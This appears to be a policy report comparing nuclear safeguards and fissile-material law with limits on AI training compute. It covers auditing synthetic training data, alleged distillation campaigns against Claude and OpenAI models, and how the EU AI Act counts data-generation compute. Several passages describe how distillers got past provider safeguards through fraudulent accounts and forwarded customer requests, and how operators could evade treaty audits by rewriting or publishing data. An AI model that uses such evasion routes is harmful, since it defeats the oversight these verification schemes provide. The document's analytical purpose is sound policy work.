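| Tokens Google processed in a month (May 2026) | 3.2 quadrillion | 12,800 terabytes |

A large reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, in numbered, intensely radioactive assemblies. A drive holding a year's best outputs fits in a coat pocket, and no detector at the gate could distinguish it from an empty drive. Sending 4 terabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours. Compression would shorten the transfer, since it typically reduces text to about a third of its size.

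Inspectors who searched the storage might still catch a careless operator, because question-and-answer pairs with scores attached are easy to recognise. But a large data centre also holds thousands of terabytes of customers' files, many of them encrypted, and the operator has innocent reasons to keep its own logs, including billing and investigating abuse.

One form of training data, the probability of every possible next token, is bulky. With 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each, saving these probabilities for a trillion tokens of text requires 200,000 terabytes, or several thousand drives, which inspectors could hardly miss. A developer can use far less storage by saving only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step.

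### Why text has no material balance

Inspectors can draw up a material balance for a reprocessing plant because plutonium that leaves the plant is no longer inside it.

Plutonium accounting doesn't work for text, because sending a file leaves the original in place. If a laboratory holds 4 terabytes of outputs and declares that it sent them to a partner, its books show nothing left, but an inspector would still find all 4 terabytes. The "material unaccounted for" would be minus 4 terabytes, although nothing is wrong. If an employee secretly copies the same files, the laboratory still holds 4 terabytes, and the figure is exactly zero. A theft of plutonium would raise the figure, even if measurement error hid the increase.

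The amount of data is also unstable. An operator can delete a corpus and later generate equivalent text from the saved prompts and settings, or discard 99% of the text and keep the part that matters for training. It can also have a model rewrite every document, which changes all the bytes but preserves most of what a student model would learn.

Inspectors could balance an account of chip-hours, because nobody can copy an hour of computing. They could use the total to calculate the most text a site could have generated, much as reactor operators calculate the amount of plutonium in fuel from the energy it produced. For the data centre with 10,000 chips, the maximum is about 20 trillion tokens a month, more than twice the synthetic text used for Trinity Large. Inspectors would learn very little from this maximum about a site that runs a busy public service.

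### Auditing the data in a declared training run

Inspectors can tell what generated text is for once an operator declares a training run, because the operator has to state which text it will use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already gives inspectors access to training data before large runs that need approval.

An audit could begin with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The operator gives inspectors a hash of the whole dataset before the training run starts, so it can't replace the data later without being detected. During the run, the operator saves the model's parameters at intervals. Inspectors then choose a few intervals, repeat the training for each on the declared data, and check that the resulting parameters match the saved ones.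 Baker and colleagues list this technique, known as proof-of-learning, among the options for analysis with external sensors.

These steps would establish what text the run used, but not where it came from. A sample of 300 documents will probably include some undeclared synthetic text if it makes up 1% of the dataset, but the inspector also has to recognise it. Much of Trinity Large's synthetic data consists of rewritten web pages, and a well-written page carries no obvious sign of who or what wrote it. Developers could add watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that a program can detect later. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) mentions watermarks as a possible protection but does not test them.

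The audit also covers only runs large enough to declare. The step that improved Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, a twentieth of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

### Tracing training data back to inference logs

Defenders of a training limit can reply that inspectors don't need to find hidden text if every document in a declared run has to have a known origin. The scheme would combine the checks above:

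1. The operator logs each declared act of inference and sends inspectors a hash of each output.
2. Inspectors re-run a random sample to confirm that the logs are accurate.
3. Before a training run, the operator lists the origin of every document, such as a licensed book, a web page or an entry in an inference log.
4. Inspectors hash the documents that the operator lists as model outputs and look for the same codes in the logs.

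Inspectors would need little storage. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long. If the average output is 1,000 tokens long, a trillion tokens produce a billion hashes, which fit in 32 gigabytes. The operator keeps the text, so the inspectors learn little about its customers. Short answers need extra protection, because anyone could hash "yes" and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each answer before hashing it.

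With such a scheme, a regulator could count how many of a dataset's tokens came from inference and how much computation was used to generate them. This is more like counting fuel assemblies than balancing the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because each output gets something like a serial number.

However, removing even a comma from an output changes its hash, and developers nearly always clean, shorten and reformat text before training on it. The operator would therefore also have to log each change so that inspectors could repeat it. This would be tedious but feasible for a company that wants its training run approved.

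Text from outside the logs is a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring inference is difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy of a deployed model. At the generation rate assumed above, 16 chips could write a corpus the size of SYNTH in about two and a half months, and small models that anyone can download would be faster, whereas Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Some text would also predate the treaty, and some would reach the dataset through the public web, which already contains both model-written and human-written pages.

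Inspectors could monitor the outputs of strong models more easily than those of weak ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strict security to keep a deployed model's parameters inside a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. If the strongest models run only in such data centres, every output they produce is logged at least once. The remaining difficulty is that customers also receive the outputs.

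### Unauthorised distillation as a test

American AI companies already face a similar problem to the inspectors', because they sell outputs to millions of customers and want to know which of them are using those outputs to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. The companies are better placed than any inspector would be, since they run the computers, can usually read the requests and know who pays. Even so, according to Jiang, a request made for distillation looks to the provider like any other, and the provider cannot see what the customer later does with the answer.

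Distillation is legitimate in many settings. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" by unauthorised access and by who benefits, not by any feature of the computation. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, also distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

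The accusations grew steadily during 2026. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. At about the same time, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

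Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published more detailed figures on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

Anthropic says that single prompts revealed little. In its example, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer might also request. The pattern became clear only when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Investigators then linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Details attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of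 the company's senior staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gave counts for five of them, covering periods of different lengths. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout its period.

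| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The Alibaba figure overlaps in time with an earlier count, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. If both counts used the same method, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, which suggests that the June accusation did not stop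 the campaign.

These quantities are large enough to matter for training. If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 useful tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 terabytes. That is three-quarters as much synthetic text as Microsoft generated for phi-4.

OpenAI made its own disclosure on 30 September. It accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, published by the news site Semafor. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that the campaign dated back to July and that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people linked to Moonshot.

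### What the test implies for inspectors

The best evidence in these cases came from the traces left by concealment. The laboratories could not buy access openly, because Anthropic does not sell its services in China, so they allegedly used false identities and intermediaries. A company that generates data from its own model does not need false accounts, so an inspector at its data centre would have only the weaker clues, such as repetitive prompts and heavy use in a few subjects.

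Even those clues can be missing. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. If the report is right, the training data came from real users asking ordinary questions, and nothing in their prompts could have shown that the answers would be used for training.

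Attempts to make outputs less useful for training a student model have had limited success, and Jiang found that most of the defences he tested did little. Anthropic claims that early evidence shows its newer safeguards reducing the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK, but outsiders have not checked this figure. Unnamed sources in the same report say that the restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's models. A treaty that covered only some providers would likewise push distillers towards the others.

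### Terms of service, government action and denials

The main rules against training on another company's outputs are currently contractual. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them, with some exceptions, to use outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic says that the February campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Such terms bind customers but don't stop a provider from training on its own model's outputs, a practice Anthropic calls routine among leading laboratories.

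The US government has mostly responded with warnings. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reports that the White House planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

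On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that it names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Ten billion tokens would fill 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anthropic's September report names five of the six, all but StepFun, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not in MeriTalk's list. The agencies go further than the companies by calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

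Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared. Fortune (2026) treats the February accusations as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

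The public can't settle the dispute from what either side has released. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the latest claims. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. An inspector with access to both the American companies' logs of what their models wrote and the Chinese companies' training datasets could search the datasets for passages from the logs. Many matches would be strong evidence of copying, but finding none would be much weaker evidence against it, because the developer could have rewritten the text first.

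## Where nuclear law separates reactor operation from production

Inspectors can record plutonium at every stage of the fuel cycle, but governments have to decide which stages a state may carry out freely and which need permission. They have divided the stages in several different ways since 1946. The first proposal would have kept most of today's power reactors out of national control.

### The plan of 1946

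In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, how the world could control atomic energy. A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the work, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published that March, proposed giving an international agency a monopoly on dangerous activities and leaving the safe ones to national governments and private companies.

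An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. It was dangerous if it helped someone obtain raw material, produce enough fissile material of suitable quality, or turn that material into a weapon. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though a miner would still need an enrichment plant and a weapons factory to make a weapon. Any plant that could make bomb material after a minor change in how it ran was also dangerous.

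| Activity | Classification in 1946 |
|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in research and medicine | Safe |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with no other uranium or thorium present | Safe, with some supervision |
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and separating the plutonium | Dangerous |
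| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous |

The consultants put plutonium-making reactors and separation plants in the same category. An ordinary light-water reactor would therefore count as dangerous.

To count as safe, a power reactor had to use up fissile material without making more. It would run on uranium-235 or plutonium that the agency had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which made the material unsuitable for weapons but still usable in reactors. The agency's own dangerous reactors and plants would have to make this fuel first. They would generate roughly as much power in the process as the safe reactors did, so about half of all nuclear power would remain an international monopoly. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one safe reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

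### Why denaturing failed

Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the report's "heart & soul". Twelve scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, were more cautious in a statement the State Department released on 9 April, twelve days after the report came out. They included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg.

They expected denaturing to help but wrote that no system of control could rely on it alone. Some denatured materials would still explode, though much less effectively. A state could also remove the added isotope in a smaller version of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, the processing would take some months. Denaturing could therefore delay a state by a year only if inspectors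 were reasonably sure that no state had a hidden plant.

Plutonium-240 is the isotope that denatures plutonium, and the long dispute over reactor-grade plutonium is largely about how little protection it gives. In *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Podvig (2016) notes that the IAEA classes reactor-grade plutonium as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make an explosive from it without enriching it or changing it into another element.

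Diluting uranium works much better. At 20% uranium-235, a bomb would need about 400 kg of uranium, even with a reflector around the core to send escaping neutrons back, and below about 6% the uranium cannot explode. But the isotope that dilutes it is uranium-238, and a reactor turns some of that into plutonium, even when the fresh fuel is useless for a bomb.

The political half of the plan failed first. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union rejected it, and governments never set up the agency. From 1953 the United States helped other countries acquire reactors under its Atoms for Peace programme. States came to own reactors that Lilienthal's panel had wanted to reserve for an international body.

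The panel had expected the line to move as the technology changed. It wrote that an agency unable to keep re-examining the line would not deserve confidence.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The NPT lets states run the reactors that the 1946 plan would have withheld from them, on condition that they accept inspection.

In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and in Article III they agree to accept safeguards. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for the resulting safeguards agreements. It applies safeguards to all "source or special fissionable material". Source material is natural or depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Article III also bars parties from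 supplying a state without nuclear weapons with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with the ban on weapons, and commits them to help one another do so.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention reprocessing. Iran and several other states read Article IV as covering the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. American governments have generally replied that it grants no specific right to either, and that a state with separated plutonium is too close to a weapon for inspectors to give useful warning. The broad reading fits the wording better, because the drafters stated their prohibitions explicitly and did not include reprocessing.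 The American concern is about warning time, which governments can address by other means.

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons may run a reactor, reprocess the fuel and store the plutonium, if the IAEA can account for all of it. The treaty does not limit how much plutonium the reactor may produce, but the state must record every kilogram.

### Two meanings of "production"

Paragraph 107 of INFCIRC/153 lists the events that change how much nuclear material a site holds. The increases include imports, receipts from other sites and "nuclear production", which the IAEA defines as the production of special fissionable material in a reactor. A state does nothing wrong by reporting nuclear production. If a year's spent fuel contains 200 kg of plutonium, the operator records 200 kg as nuclear production and records the uranium that split or turned into something else as "nuclear loss".

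The same agreement treats reactors much more lightly than plants that handle separated plutonium. It limits routine inspection of a reactor to one-sixth of a person-year annually, or 50 working days. For a large plutonium plant, the maximum number of inspection days is

30 × √E,

where E is the larger of the plant's inventory and its annual throughput, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 2,700 inspection days, 54 times the maximum for a reactor. Inspectors give such a plant 24 hours' notice of a routine visit, compared with a week for most reactors.

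Negotiators use "production" in a narrower sense when they discuss a fissile material cutoff treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed this proposed treaty in 1993. It would ban every state that joins, including those that already have nuclear weapons, from making more plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons.

The United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) lists three ways to "produce fissile material": separating it from the fission products in irradiated material, enriching uranium to 20% or more, and raising the share of plutonium-239 in plutonium by separating isotopes. The list does not include running a reactor.

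The draft's definition of fissile material, on the other hand, includes anything that contains plutonium. Spent fuel in a pond therefore counts as fissile material, but not yet as produced. Suppose a reactor discharges fuel before the treaty takes effect. If the state separates the plutonium after that date and puts it in a bomb, it breaks the treaty, even though the plutonium formed before the treaty applied. If the state had separated the plutonium before the treaty took effect, it could legally use it in weapons.

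The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009) defines production in almost the same way. Japan, Canada and the Netherlands submitted this draft to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that would negotiate the treaty, but did not adopt it as their official position (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *IPFM draft FM(C)T now official document of United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2010).

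Even this narrow definition needed a minimum production capacity. Six months earlier, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Draft FM(C)T Article-by-article explanation* (2009) had defined a production facility as any facility able to produce fissile material. That would have included mass spectrometers, laboratory instruments that separate isotopes in trivial amounts. The later draft suggested a minimum of one-tenth of a significant quantity a year, which is 0.8 kg of plutonium.

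### Why the definitions differ

Nuclear material accounting needs to include plutonium from the time it forms. If the IAEA started counting only at separation, a state could move spent fuel from a storage pond to a secret reprocessing plant, and the accounts would show no loss because they had never included that plutonium.

A ban works better when few people perform the banned act and performing it is evidence of their intentions. More than 400 power reactors make plutonium, while only a handful of plants separate it in quantity. Both draft fissile material cutoff treaties ban production only for weapons. Defining production to include reactor operation would therefore not have closed any power station, but it would have required someone to judge the purpose of every reactor in every member state.

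Which material a cutoff treaty covers also affects how much inspectors have to track. Shea (1999), in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, points out that safeguards agreements do not use the term "fissile material", so the treaty's drafters have to define it. Podvig compares the main candidate definitions.

| Definition of fissile material | Plutonium that inspectors would follow |
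|---|---|
| Special fissionable material, as in the IAEA's statute | All of it, including plutonium in spent fuel, until it is used up or practically irrecoverable |
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium of almost every grade, until it goes back into a reactor |
| Intermediate-grade material (above roughly 60–70% plutonium-239) | Almost none from civilian power reactors |
| Weapons-grade material (above 90–95% plutonium-239) | Virtually none from civilian programmes |

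The last two definitions revive the 1946 hope that isotopes can distinguish safe plutonium from dangerous plutonium. Podvig considers the intermediate grade largely redundant because it would exempt nearly as much plutonium as the weapons-grade definition and would complicate the treaty.

Defining production as separation would let a state with nuclear weapons keep irradiating uranium in a military reactor, discharge the fuel early, and store it with weapons-grade plutonium inside. Under the American draft, the state could then withdraw on three months' notice and start separating the plutonium.

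The American draft of a fissile material cutoff treaty did not provide for inspections. The United States argued in its *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) that even very intrusive verification would not give high confidence that states were complying, and that weak verification might make governments less watchful. It described its definitions as suited to a treaty without verification. The International Panel on Fissile Materials replied that the IAEA could verify a cutoff as effectively as it verifies the NPT, using largely the same methods. The panel's own draft would shut down or convert the plants that had separated plutonium for weapons, and its commentary recommends IAEA monitoring of all spent fuel.

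The panel bans separating plutonium for weapons but still wants someone to count the plutonium that reactors make. A training limit could likewise require a record of stored outputs without banning inference. Without that record, a ban that starts at the training run would leave the stockpiled outputs unaccounted for.

### Partial separation and exempt uses

Podvig describes new ways of processing spent fuel, some of which leave the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements or with some of the fission products. This makes it less clear whether the plutonium has been separated, and a state could argue that the product is still irradiated material and so exempt from further monitoring. Podvig would make any exemption depend on how much radiation remains, and found that none of the methods then under consideration left enough radiation to protect the plutonium.

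Exemptions by purpose also cause problems. The American draft would let states produce highly enriched uranium for naval reactors, which consume an estimated 3,200 kg a year. Inspectors would have to confirm, without learning secrets about submarine design, that none of it went into weapons. Podvig thinks this is possible, but nobody has yet worked out the procedures.

Frank von Hippel and Masafumi Takubo proposed widening the cutoff treaty to ban all plutonium separation, civilian as well as military (Princeton University, 2022). This would be simpler to verify, since any working reprocessing plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. It would also require Japan and France to abandon a fuel policy they have followed for decades.

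None of these definitions has been tested in practice, because the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, has never agreed on a treaty text. Meyer (2018) writes in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report* that experts from 25 countries unanimously agreed on recommendations, but he saw little prospect of progress.

### How suppliers control separation

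In the absence of a treaty that bans reprocessing, the countries that sell reactors and fuel have restricted it through their terms of sale.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting governments, publishes guidelines through the IAEA. Under these guidelines, members should sell reactors, fuel and similar items to a state without nuclear weapons only if it has accepted safeguards on all its present and future peaceful nuclear material. Members should also follow "a policy of restraint" for sensitive technology such as reprocessing plants (IAEA, 2012). The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law.

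Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before the United States exports reactors or fuel. Since 1978, each new agreement with a state without nuclear weapons has had to include a promise not to reprocess without American consent. The promise covers American-supplied fuel and plutonium that forms in it or in an American-supplied reactor. The customer needs no permission to make plutonium by running the reactor but does need permission to separate it, perhaps decades later.

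OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models has a similar form, because it lets customers generate text but restricts what they do with it. The American government has stronger means of enforcement, since its customers accept inspectors and need more fuel every year or two.

#### Japan

The consent right is stricter for some customers than for others. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to the start of Japan's Tokai plant and at first allowed it to process only a limited amount of fuel. The agreement that took effect in 1988 replaced such case-by-case decisions with advance consent, so Japan can reprocess at listed plants without asking each time. Its initial 30-year term ended in July 2018, and it now continues automatically unless either government ends it with six months' notice.

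Japan had about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, or 5,500 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. In 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission promised not to let the stock grow beyond its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. Advance consent removes the supplier's chance to object before each batch of plutonium is separated. The United States could still end the agreement, but that would be a serious step against an ally over a single shipment of fuel.

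#### South Korea

In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant while secretly exploring nuclear weapons, and gave up the purchase under American pressure. Its current agreement with the United States, in force since November 2015, does not give general consent to reprocessing. It does allow early steps of pyroprocessing, which treats spent fuel in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements.

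South Korean politicians have long objected that Japan gets better terms from the United States. In a joint fact sheet with South Korea in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to peaceful enrichment and reprocessing there, subject to the two countries' existing agreement and American law. This was a political commitment to change the terms, but it did not itself give consent to either activity.

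#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. Its 2009 agreement with the United States prohibits enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, as does its own nuclear law. It has since brought four large South Korean-designed reactors into service at Barakah, so a country can evidently run a substantial nuclear power programme without separating plutonium.

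The United States also promised the UAE that it would not give better terms to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If it does, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. This became relevant in November 2025, when the United States and Saudi Arabia announced they had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation. If the Saudi agreement permits enrichment or reprocessing, the UAE has grounds to seek the same.

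#### Bushehr

Russia uses a different method at Bushehr, the power station it built on Iran's Gulf coast. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and Iran may run the reactor, but Iran has to return the used fuel, along with the plutonium in it.

Spent fuel has to cool for several years before anyone can ship it. A reactor of this size produces about 200 kg of plutonium a year, so it accumulates a tonne, or 125 significant quantities, in the five years before the first shipment is due. Take-back therefore limits the stock without eliminating it, and only if the shipments happen. Iran had also promised in its 2015 nuclear deal not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years. That deal had collapsed by September 2025, when the UN sanctions it had lifted came back into force, making the arrangement with Russia a more important barrier than before.

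### India's 1974 explosion

India's first nuclear explosive shows what can happen when a supplier allows a reactor to operate but does not control plutonium separation. Canada supplied a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but it did not have to accept inspections, and neither supplier had a right to approve reprocessing.

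A reactor of this type and size can make roughly 9 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. It can also make weapons-grade plutonium without looking suspicious, since researchers have many reasons to irradiate fuel briefly. India built its own reprocessing plant at Trombay in the 1960s, separated the plutonium, and exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

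The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada and the United States had warned India beforehand that they did not accept such an explosion as a peaceful use, but the original agreements did not explicitly rule it out. The NPT had already closed that loophole for its members by banning "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but India had not joined.

There was no inspection, no requirement for consent before separating plutonium, and no definition of peaceful use that excluded explosives, so India's government needed only to reinterpret its own promise. Much of today's legal distinction between running a reactor and separating plutonium was a response to India's explosion. Canada soon ended its nuclear cooperation with India, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the US Congress put the consent requirement into law in 1978.

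### North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea had far more controls on paper. It built a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, similar in design to the British Magnox stations, and started it in 1986, a few months after joining the NPT. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

When inspectors finally arrived in 1992, the North Koreans said they had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had recovered less than 100 grams. The IAEA tested this with samples from the reprocessing plant. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the proportion of americium shows when someone last separated the plutonium. The samples indicated that the North Koreans had done so several times. The inspectors couldn't tell how much plutonium was missing, but they had good evidence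 that the declaration was false.

The IAEA then asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the decision in June. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods in a way that prevented inspectors from sampling them to reconstruct the reactor's history.

That October, an agreement with the United States froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Inspectors watched the site while technicians sealed the rods in cans. The fuel was supposed to leave the country once two promised light-water reactors reached an advanced stage of construction, but they never reached that stage.

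For eight years, inspectors could account for those rods almost perfectly. The agreement broke down in late 2002 over a dispute about secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and reprocessed the rods that year. The rods probably yielded about 25 kg of plutonium, or three significant quantities. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

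Accounting worked at Yongbyon: it exposed the false declaration and kept the canned fuel under observation. Enforcement failed because no government could or would make North Korea admit inspectors to the waste sites, or stop it from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1994 agreement also left spent fuel at the same site as a plant that could separate its plutonium. Taking the rods out of the country early, as the Bushehr agreement requires, would have deprived North Korea of that plutonium. A UAE-style ban on reprocessing would have helped only while North Korea chose to obey it.

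The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images. In 2025 it reported signs that the Yongbyon plant was reprocessing another load of fuel from the same reactor.

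## How compute rules count the generation of training data

Nuclear lawyers had to decide whether plutonium production begins in the reactor or at the reprocessing plant. Lawmakers who regulate AI by the size of a training run must similarly decide whether to count the generation of training text, which may take far more computation than training on it. The European Union (EU) counts this generation towards its main limit, with several exceptions. The main American laws do not mention it, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not count it but restricts research on it.

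### The two European counts

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

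Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the limit but does not define cumulative computation. Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital creates no duty of its own.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers, as a general rule, to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. Providers have to count the forward passes that generated synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. (A forward pass is one run of a model's calculation from input to output, and it produces the next token.) They also have to count the computation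 that generated rejected text. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all 100 to get the 10.

A developer that selects generated data more strictly therefore reports more computation for the same amount of training data. Keeping one token in a hundred instead of one in ten multiplies the computation counted per kept token by ten. This makes some sense in a law that uses computation as a stand-in for capability, since stricter selection usually gives better data.

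The guidelines use a narrower count to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They treat 10²³ FLOP as one sign that it is, and count towards that figure only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer may therefore have two totals for one model, and only the total for systemic risk includes data generation. Counting data generation does not change phi-4's status, because training alone exceeds 10²³ FLOP and the total with data generation is only about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

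The European Commission first proposed a lower limit of 10²² FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), then raised it tenfold. It decided that several of the small models behind the first figure, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Providers may estimate their totals by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission promises to revise the guidelines as technology and practice change, though its page still had the July 2025 text in August 2026.

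### What a developer may leave out

The exemptions matter as much as the general rule. These are the ones that affect data generation:

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Generation experiments that fail, if the developer discards the results | No |
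| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a model that scores outputs | No |
| Tests that do not improve the model | No |

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer that trains on SYNTH, for example, does not have to count the computation that PleIAs and its partners used to generate it. But the exemption covers publicly accessible data whoever made it. On a plain reading, a developer could therefore publish its own corpus just before training and not count the computation used to generate it, although its competitors could then use the corpus too.

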